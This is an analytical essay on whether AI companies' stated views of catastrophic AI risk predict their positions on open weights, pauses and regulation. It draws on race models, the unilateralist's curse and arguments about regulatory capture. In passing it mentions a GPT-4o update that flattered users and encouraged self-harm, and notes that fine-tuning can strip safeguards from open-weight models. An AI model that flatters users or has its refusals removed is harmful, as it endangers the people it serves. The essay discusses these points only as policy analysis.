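# Does an AI developer's view of how dangerous AI is predict its support for restricted release and regulation?

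## What developers say about the danger, and what would count as predicting their policies

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Their leaders publicly disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Some tell legislators and interviewers that it carries catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or of a permanent loss of human control. Others seldom raise the subject, and a few dismiss it. The companies also disagree about who should be able to use the most capable models, what a developer should promise before releasing one, and what the law should require. A natural guess is that a company's view of the danger shapes its policy positions. Critics of the industry guess instead that companies support whatever rules suit their business and talk about danger accordingly.

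Both guesses became easier to examine in 2026, when several developers began asking for limits on themselves. By July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing work on the most advanced models, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause. But a pause would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms, and no company promised to stop first. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people.

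Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, a safety bill for the most capable AI models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it.

### Access, commitments and law

Developers decide how much access to give each time they release a model. The most open form of release is to publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and alter it. The company cannot undo this, because copies stay in circulation. Mistral of France and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish weights, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build closed models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. In the most restricted form of release, the company gives a model, or its riskier functions, only to selected users. In April 2026, Anthropic released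 Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, only to a handful of trusted organisations.

Safety commitments are promises a developer makes about its own conduct. They usually take the form of a safety framework, a company's written rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. The company writes the framework itself and can later change it.

Regulation binds a company whether or not it agrees, but bills differ widely in what they require. Some require developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, while a licensing system would require them to get permission before release. American companies also take positions on pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. These positions are hard to score because companies that want more restriction and companies that want less will both say they favour a single national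 standard. The first group wants a strict federal law in place of weaker state laws, and the second wants to remove state laws and put little in their place.

A policy counts as restrictive if it limits who can use, copy or build a model, or if it sets conditions on training or releasing one. Companies can be restrictive in one respect and permissive in another, which a single score for "support for safety" would hide. Mistral, for example, publishes weights but has signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta declined to sign.

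### What the companies say

A stated view of danger is what a company or its leaders say in public about the size of the risk. The simplest record of such a view is a signature on a public statement, such as the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. The Statement is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Statement is useful for comparing companies because everyone signed the same words. However, it shows little about how large each signer thinks the risk is, since a signer might put it at one per cent or at fifty. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to supporting a particular law.

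The fullest outside rating is the "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement" indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute's researchers gather blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, and look at how often, specifically and prominently leaders discuss catastrophic outcomes. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June.

The wording of the entries is more useful than the grades, because the institute's reviewers don't grade this indicator separately. They give one grade for a group of ten indicators on information sharing, where Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, xAI a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−. Another of the ten is the company's record on AI safety legislation, and the top grade is meant for companies that advocate stronger standards to legislators. Because the grades already reflect support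 for legislation, testing whether they predict that support would be partly circular.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale inside the entries. The institute's definition leaves out safety frameworks, yet its researchers cite Meta's latest framework as a sign of growing concern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and the researchers treat this as a sign that he had become more optimistic. But the framework and the testimony are policy positions, and the question is whether views of the danger predict such positions. The classes in the table below are therefore based, as far as possible, on what people said about the danger itself.

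The institute's own campaigning on this subject also matters. One of its seven reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 Statement, and another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. Mistral came last in the ranking and told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing models, NDTV reported. Readers can still check the quotations and signatures, whatever they think of the grades.

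"Often" in the table means a company's leaders and its official communications both regularly stress catastrophic risk. "Sometimes" covers companies that raise it irregularly and companies whose senior figures differ on it. "Rarely" means the company raises it seldom or in passing, and "disputes" means its leaders argue against the concern. The categories are ranked, but the distances between them are not measured.

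| Developer | Class, mid-2026 | Dated statement | Signers of the 2023 Statement | Indicator, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Often | Chief executive Dario Amodei, 2026: humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power"; roughly 25% chance of catastrophic outcomes | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah | Among the most consistent and proactive communicators |
| OpenAI | Sometimes | Company post, November 2025: risks of superintelligent systems are "potentially catastrophic" | Sam Altman, Wojciech Zaremba, Adam D'Angelo | Leaders sometimes discuss extreme risk; Altman slightly more optimistic over time |
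| Google DeepMind | Sometimes | Hassabis, 2025: unclear "how controllable" superintelligence will be | Hassabis, Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim | DeepMind's leaders discuss it regularly; Google's do not |
| xAI | Sometimes | Chief executive Elon Musk, in court, 2026: AI "could kill us all" | Co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu | Musk has a long record of warnings; the company's own communications have none |
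| Meta | Rarely | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, 2024: deception by AI is among "longer-term theoretical risks" | None listed | Muted in the past; more emphasis since a 2025 change of leadership |
| Microsoft | Not classed | – | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer | Not covered |
| Amazon | Not classed | – | – | Not covered |
| DeepSeek | Rarely | Researcher Chen Deli, 2025: pessimistic about AI's effect on society, chiefly through the end of work | None listed | Leadership silent; researchers engage a little more |
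| Mistral | Disputes | Chief executive Arthur Mensch, 2026: warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics" | None listed | Leadership dismisses the concern |
| Nvidia | Not classed | – | – | Not covered |

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are unclassified because the institute does not rate them, and the signatures of two Microsoft executives in 2023 do not show how often the company's leaders talk about the danger. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so each has a financial interest in a developer that warns of catastrophe but may not share that developer's view. Including these two companies would help separate the influence of money from the influence of belief.

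Each developer's class also needs a date, because later statements can change it. OpenAI's place in the table reflects the record up to June 2026, and Altman's later remarks would move it up. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, he wrote in a post on 14 September that AI could go very badly in two ways. Humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could become concentrated in a single person or company.

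Three of the entries don't show disagreements among a developer's leaders. Hassabis has called AI a dual-use technology like nuclear energy that could be "terribly destructive". His boss, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that the "biggest risk could be missing out", and in 2026 he spoke of risk mainly in terms of the digital divide and changes to the workforce. Google belongs to the trade bodies that lobby on AI bills, so Pichai's statements may be a better guide to its legislative positions, even if Hassabis's better reflect what the laboratory's researchers worry about. At xAI, the warnings come almost entirely from Musk.

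Meta's recorded view of the danger shifted when its speakers changed, but there is no clear sign that Zuckerberg, who was in charge throughout, changed his mind. In its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute still quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called fears of existential risk "complete B.S." LeCun left in November 2025, and the institute dropped the quotation. Before joining Meta, Alexandr Wang, who now leads its superintelligence laboratory, co-wrote a paper warning that rogue actors could use such systems to engineer bioweapons.

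### Stated view and private belief

What leaders say in public may overstate or understate what they believe. A warning can draw attention to a company's technology and win it a hearing with officials. Critics of the 2023 Statement suspected public relations or regulatory capture, meaning regulation that an industry obtains or shapes for its own benefit. A reassuring tone can also help a company, by calming customers and legislators who might otherwise act. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world". By 2025 he was writing that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". He may have learned something in between, or he may have been addressing a different audience, and we can't tell which from the statements alone.

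Silence is even harder to interpret. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had instructed the company not to engage with the media without approval. DeepSeek's silence may therefore reflect a state instruction rather than anyone's opinion of the risk.

Remarks made inside a company help a little in judging what its leaders believe. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals that people in the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. But leaders may also tailor what they say to employees, and the head of a closely watched company has to expect such a talk to leak.

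Developers' numerical estimates of the danger are often harder to compare than their verbal descriptions. Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". In 2024 Musk gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad". Altman and Hassabis have said only that their figure is above zero. These estimates have no common outcome, period or assumptions about what people will do to prevent the harm, so ranking companies by them would give a false impression of precision.

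Economists put more trust in a costly signal, an action that someone would be unwilling to take without holding the belief it expresses. Signing the 2023 Statement required little of signatories. A second open letter, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, was more demanding. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. By June 2026 six staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had signed it, but nobody in the leadership of those companies had. The only chief executive to sign among the nine companies in the index was Peng Zhang of Z.ai, a Chinese developer. His case suggests that signing even a demanding letter can require little, since Z.ai had by then published no safety framework, although it had joined the 2024 pledge by developers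 to produce one.

The Future of Life Institute finds that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, which makes stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for practice. This doesn't settle whether the leaders are sincere, since someone can fear an outcome and still feel unable to stop contributing to it. Inferring belief from conduct alone wouldn't help either. If withholding a profitable model counts as proof that a company fears catastrophe, then the claim that fearful companies withhold models becomes true by definition.

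### Three meanings of "predict"

The weakest claim is that companies that stress danger more are more likely to support restrictive policies. Data from a single point in time is enough to test it. Companies' positions on the Illinois bill, SB 315, provide a small test, and they partly fit the claim. Anthropic, the only company in the top class, endorsed the bill, and Meta, in a low class, belonged to a trade body that opposed it. The three companies classed as "sometimes" differed. OpenAI supported the bill, Google was represented by the same trade body as Meta, and xAI took no public position. Membership of a trade body is weaker evidence of a company's position than the company's own letter.

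Those five companies are also a very small sample. If exactly one had supported a bill, it would have been Anthropic one time in five by chance alone. Examining more bills helps less than one might expect, because a company's policy staff tend to take the same position from one bill to the next.

A stronger claim is that stated views forecast positions that companies have not yet taken. To test this, an analyst has to classify each company by its stated views before its position is known, or hindsight will influence which quotations the analyst chooses. The institute's researchers had recorded the companies' stances on SB 315 by the same date as the companies' statements about risk, so the Illinois comparison is not a forecast. A forecast from stated views should also be more accurate than simpler ones. One simpler forecast is that a company will repeat its last position. Another is that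 companies which publish weights will oppose new rules, while companies which sell closed access will accept them. If adding stated views doesn't improve those two forecasts, the views have little predictive value, even if they match the outcome.

The strongest claim is that a company's view of the danger causes its policy position, so that its policy would change if its leaders came to see more or less danger and nothing else changed. The main obstacle to showing this is a confounder, a third factor that influences both, and the obvious candidate is the business model. A company that keeps its weights private loses little from limits on open release and may win customers by sounding careful. A company that gives its weights away has reason to resist such limits and to play down the danger that would justify them. Views and positions would then correlate even if neither affected the other.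 Causation may also run the other way, if a company chooses its lobbying position first and then describes the risk to match.

The best evidence on whether a developer's views shape its policies would come from a change in views that did not change the company's interests, such as the arrival of a new leader with different opinions. LeCun's departure from Meta and Wang's arrival looks like an example, but only if Meta's commercial plans did not change at the same time. A legislator who wants to know which companies will back a bill needs only a reliable forecast, but a campaigner who hopes to win a company's support by convincing its leaders that the danger is real needs views to affect policy.

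## Why a belief in greater danger should lead to support for restrictions, and where the reasoning can fail

Other things being equal, a developer that sees more danger in AI should want more restriction. A developer should favour limits on who can use, copy or build a future model if it believes that such a model could cause a catastrophe, that the limits would make the catastrophe less likely, and that this reduction in risk outweighs the limits' drawbacks. A second developer that differs only in thinking a catastrophe less likely would expect less benefit from the same limits and may reasonably reject them.

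Developers who disagree about how dangerous AI is usually differ in other ways too. They can also disagree about whether restriction works, what its downsides are and whether anyone else would comply, and some views on these questions give a worried developer reason to oppose restrictions.

### Why open weights are the sharpest case

The argument is strongest for publishing a model's weights, because a developer cannot take them back if it later sees more danger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. People were downloading that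 model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The developer of a closed model can also filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and cut off abusive customers. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the filters and fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protections built into open weights can only make misuse take more work.

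A developer can withhold a model's weights now and publish them later if its fears prove unfounded, but it cannot undo publication. A developer that is unsure about the danger therefore has a reason to wait, even if its best guess is that release would be harmless. The reason is strongest when waiting does little harm and further testing would reduce the doubt. Worried and unworried developers should therefore differ more over open weights than over policies such as incident reporting. Their business models also differ most over open weights, which makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from their beliefs about danger.

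### A worked example

A simple inequality makes the assumptions explicit. A developer restricts if

a × p × L > c

where p is the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, a is the share of the risk that the restriction removes, and c is the cost to the developer. The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose a developer puts the probability of a catastrophe, p, at 0.1 and the loss from it, L, at 1,000. Restricting its own models while its rivals carry on might remove only 0.05 of the risk and cost it 10 in lost business. The benefit is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5, which is less than the cost, so it does not restrict them. A rule that binds every developer might remove 0.8 of the risk, which raises the benefit to 80. The rule might also cost this developer only 4, because its rivals bear the same burden and cannot use the rule to take its customers. The developer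 therefore supports the rule. Another developer that puts p at 0.002 but agrees about everything else gets a benefit of only 1.6 for the same cost of 4, so it opposes the rule.

| Developer's estimate of p | Restriction | Benefit (a × p × L) | Cost (c) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Alone | 5 | 10 | Does not restrict |
| 0.1 | Rule for all | 80 | 4 | Supports the rule |
| 0.002 | Alone | 0.1 | 10 | Does not restrict |
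| 0.002 | Rule for all | 1.6 | 4 | Opposes the rule |

The two developers make the same choice when acting alone and differ only in whether they support the common rule. On these numbers, supporting the rule makes sense for any developer that puts p above 0.005, while restricting alone makes sense only above 0.2. A developer's belief about danger should therefore predict its support for common rules better than it predicts unilateral restraint. A company that warns of catastrophe, asks for regulation and keeps releasing models may be acting consistently.

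The same thresholds limit what an analyst can learn from data on companies. A developer that puts the danger at 1 per cent and one that puts it at 15 per cent both back the rule, and neither restrains itself. If most companies' leaders already think the danger is high enough to support a rule, they will take the same position on it even if some are much more worried than others.

The result also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company cannot lose more than it can pay, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. If the worried developer in the example counts only its own loss of 30, the common rule benefits it by only 2.4, so it opposes the rule even though it still thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance of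 happening.

Restrictions can also harm people outside the company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, notes that almost 1 per cent of the world's people die each year. For someone who gives priority to people alive today, even a short delay to a technology that might greatly reduce deaths does serious harm. A developer can hold that view and still have a high estimate of p.

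### Why worried developers may keep racing

Competition is the most familiar reason fear of a catastrophe might not produce caution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

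A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, each settles on a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the range over which skill varies. That range determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. No team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

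With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the danger disappears. Every team knows exactly how likely its choices are to cause a disaster. Those that accept the danger do so because choosing more safety would make them more likely to lose.

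Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by cheating. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't cut safety in the same way. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together set a minimum standard of safety that AI still lacks. They argue that cooperation is easier when companies trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if others cheat, gain little by cheating themselves, and would all suffer badly if everyone cheated. A belief in catastrophic risk directly affects only the last condition, how badly companies expect to suffer if everyone cheats.

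The race argument holds only if being first brings a worthwhile advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. In many industries, companies that arrive later do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. A developer that expects to catch up quickly can be more careful without losing much.

A laboratory experiment gives some evidence that competition affects development choices apart from beliefs about risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes pairs of participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a risk capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The size of the risk affected behaviour, but so did the opponent's choices, the participant's own early choices and the fear of falling behind. The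 participants are a poor stand-in for a company's board. They also bore the risk of their own unsafe choices, whereas a developer imposes much of the risk on other people, which should make it less cautious than the participants were.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. Real companies can watch their rivals and respond, which can make restraint possible without a rule. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) starts from these remarks and models two firms that must each decide when to stop developing. A firm keeps going whatever its rival does if the risk is low relative to the profits, but if the risk is high,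 it prefers to stop provided that its rival also stops.

The same two economists reach a stronger result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Each firm can now speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, the firms race. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the hazard is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses at some point to let safety or its rival catch up. The firms in this model care only about profit, so a strong enough belief in the danger can restrain even a selfish company.

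In the worked example, suppose that rivals might copy the worried developer's restraint, and that copied restraint would achieve as much as the rule and cost as little. The developer then gains 76 if they copy it and loses 5 if they don't, so it should restrict whenever it thinks the chance of being copied is above about 6 per cent. The developer that puts p at 0.002 loses whether or not rivals copy it. A company's own restraint can therefore reflect how dangerous it thinks AI is, but only in combination with how likely it thinks its competitors are to copy it.

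Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models depend on each firm seeing what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, if news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They always race forever if each has too little trust that the other is rational. In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, information has the opposite effect. With two teams and the values used above, letting the teams know each other's skill raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond to each other fits companies that release new models every few months. It also gives a worried developer a good reason to support laws that make companies disclose what they are building.

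### One optimist is enough

A dangerous model can reach the public even when developers are not racing each other. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want only the common good, and who can each take a step that affects everyone. Each person independently estimates the step's value. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include at least one person who overestimates its value and goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

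Their example uses a step with a true value of −1 and estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent. With nine, the number of companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the same formula gives 79 per cent. That figure is too high for real developers, because they read the same research and so tend to make the same mistakes, but the chance would still rise with the number of developers.

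Publishing weights fits this model well, since a single release makes them available to everyone. What the public can download therefore depends on the most optimistic developer, whatever the others believe. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, a cautious developer may conclude that withholding its own weights would only delay public access. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading models by 6 to 12 months, so the delay might be short, though it could still give others time to prepare defences. Either way, the developer again has more reason to want a common rule than to act alone.

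Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act on their own judgement, for instance by deferring to existing law or to a majority vote. If they can't consult one another, each can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, each member of a pair should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. A developer that took this advice would hold back a model it considered mildly beneficial to release, so its policy would be more restrictive than its own view of the danger implied.

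The problem is reversed when a plan needs everyone's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A pause that begins only when every major developer joins gives each developer a veto, so the one that values the pause least decides whether it happens.

Critics doubt that acting alone is usually a mistake. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues in the original paper that history does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that people in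 the past may have been too deferential, in which case a bias towards acting alone did some good. History is a weak guide to catastrophic risks in any case, because only people who survived can look back.

### When restriction seems to increase the danger

In the worked example, restriction always removes some of the risk. But a developer may believe that a particular restriction would add to the risk, in which case the value of a is negative. The higher its p, the more strongly it will then oppose the restriction. If a is −0.05, a developer that puts p at 0.1 expects the restriction to do harm worth 5, while one that puts p at 0.002 expects harm worth only 0.1. To predict which side a company will take, we therefore need to know what it thinks restriction would do as well as how dangerous it thinks AI is.

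This argument is usually about a less careful country or company. Bostrom imagines a leading developer that needs another six months to make a finished system safe. If competitors are close behind, pausing may let one that skips the safety work take the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A developer persuaded by this argument could, without contradiction, oppose strict limits in its own country while supporting an international agreement or measures that slow its foreign rivals.

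In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the case for national racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. They reject this case because racing itself raises the risk of catastrophe and makes the other side more likely to race. The disagreement depends on how the rival would respond to restraint. If it would race at full speed regardless, slowing down gives up influence for nothing. If it is racing mainly because it fears losing, slowing down could reduce the danger for both. A company can't work out which is true from its view of how dangerous AI is.

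A different objection is that restriction may concentrate power. If only a few companies can run the most capable models, those companies, or the governments that control them, may gain power that nobody else can check. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, when he said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still lists the spread of power beyond a small set of countries and laboratories among the benefits of open weights. Someone who fears both loss of control and concentrated power, as Altman said he did in September 2026, therefore has reasons both to support restriction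 and to oppose it.

Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he doubts that it reliably spreads power. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most computing power, which favours governments and those who are already wealthy. If progress depends instead on one last insight, a small group that finds it could combine it with the ideas others have shared and take control.

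Supporters of open models also argue that they help people defend themselves, because many AI systems controlled by many different people might restrain any dangerous one. Bostrom finds this unconvincing, because systems built from the same published code may share the same flaw, and because attack may be cheaper than defence. In his example, a pathogen is cheap to engineer and very costly to protect against, so giving more people the means to make one increases the danger even if nearly all of them are careful. The argument is stronger for technologies where defenders with the same tools as attackers can keep up with them.

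The safety research argument for open release is stronger. Casper and colleagues note that when DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could study a system close to the most capable ones. Bostrom expects outsiders to be particularly useful on safety, because developers deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capabilities. But a company can let selected researchers examine a model without publishing its weights, and Bostrom favours this kind of partial openness. A worried developer that justifies full release by citing research should be able to explain why such access would not be enough.

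Whether these benefits outweigh the risk depends on the model. For models too weak to be dangerous, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the benefits of open weights may exceed the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Bostrom thinks a developer could be open at first and close later, though a company that keeps the option of closing cannot credibly promise to share its most advanced systems. A developer can therefore publish the weights of a weak model and still be gravely concerned about stronger ones.

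Many people who favour open weights are not worried about catastrophe. In a statement quoted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Yann LeCun said that the dangers of proprietary AI were "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open systems. His position follows from both a low estimate of catastrophic risk and a fear of concentrated power, so we cannot tell from his case how much that fear contributes.

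### When regulators might choose the wrong rule

A developer can want regulation and still expect a particular bill not to work. Askell and colleagues warned that regulators who cannot measure how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and that badly designed rules can increase the danger to the public. Rules may also take so long to introduce that the technology has changed by then. Companies can move abroad, and governments may then compete to attract them instead of making them safer.

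In the worked example, the worried developer supported a rule that removed 80 per cent of the risk. It would oppose a bill that cost it the same but removed only 3 per cent, because the benefit would be 3 and the cost 4. Opposition to one bill is therefore weak evidence that a company doubts the danger, particularly if the bill's critics include people with no stake in the industry.

Companies that simply dislike regulation can also object to a bill's design, but the alternatives a company proposes help distinguish them from companies with real concerns about design. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is likely and a bill is too weak should be willing to propose a stronger one, and a developer that thinks the bill targets the wrong activity should be able to name the right one. If a company's leaders warn of catastrophe but reject bill after bill and never propose a version that would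 burden the company, concern about bad drafting no longer fully explains its record.

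## Commercial and reputational explanations

A company may also back a rule because it is good for business. In the preceding section, a developer restricted if a × p × L > c, and its cost, c, was positive in every example. Suppose a rule costs a developer 4 to obey but drives out rivals whose customers are worth 7 to it, so that its net cost, c, is −3. If the developer puts the probability of catastrophe, p, at 0, the left side is 0, which is more than −3, so it supports the rule. It would support the rule even if it expected the rule to make a catastrophe slightly more likely. With a at −0.05, p at 0.002 and L at 1,000, the left side is −0.1, still more than −3.

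When a rule is profitable, then, a company's support for it is almost no evidence of how much danger the company sees. Opposition can be just as uninformative. If a rule would cost a developer 100, the developer will oppose it at any p below 0.125, even if the rule would remove 80 per cent of the risk. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would therefore oppose the rule, as would a company that sees no chance of one.

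Commercial explanations of AI policy are claims about whether c is positive or negative, and for which companies.

### How an industry acquires its regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can keep out newcomers or restrict a substitute product, which companies cannot do themselves. A few companies each stand to gain a lot, so they organise and lobby, while millions of customers each lose too little for most of them to object. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is particularly prone to this kind of capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the people they regulate. Officials who recognise that they know less ask for expert advice, and the large developers employ many of the experts.

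For the most advanced models, a licence would add little to the barrier that training costs already pose to newcomers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). One expert, an economist at an American think tank, said that the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

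Stigler's point about substitutes fits AI better. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, which limits what closed developers can charge. Given the lag of 6 to 12 months mentioned earlier, a closed developer has at most about a year to sell an ability before people can get it free. A ban on publishing capable models would lengthen that period whether or not it prevented any catastrophe. Limits on open weights are therefore the restrictive policy that closed developers have the clearest commercial motive to support, and also the one with the strongest safety argument.

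### Fixed costs and the companies that can afford them

A company can profit from a rule it must obey if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Fixed costs can have this effect because they are the same for companies of any size. Suppose a law made every developer spend $10 million a year on audits and paperwork. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), and $10 million is about 0.03 per cent of that. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to spend half of it. If enough start-ups gave up and their customers moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would gain more from the law than it spent on complying.

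David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump White House on AI, has pressed this case for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026) and said that its lobbying threatened start-ups. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis had proposed it that summer, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences, because he expected every model to have to wait for testing and approval.

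On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published proposals for federal legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and audits, a 60-to-90-day pause before a developer may use a new model to build the next one, and government power to block training or release. Sacks replied that this was "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He said the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses build.

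Sacks's complaint about fixed costs supports the charge of regulatory capture better than his complaint about queues does. A queue also delays the large developers, so it protects them only if their challengers have to wait longer. The proposed pause would likewise fall hardest on the companies that use their own models to build new ones.

Anthropic usually answers that the laws it supports exempt small companies. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei wrote that the company had backed California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, and that it supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million to protect start-ups. That threshold is high enough that a start-up could grow as large as Anthropic was in 2024, when its revenue was $386 million according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, without coming under such a law. A company that wanted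 to burden start-ups would have had no reason to support this exemption. Lawfare notes, however, that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the costs of compliance.

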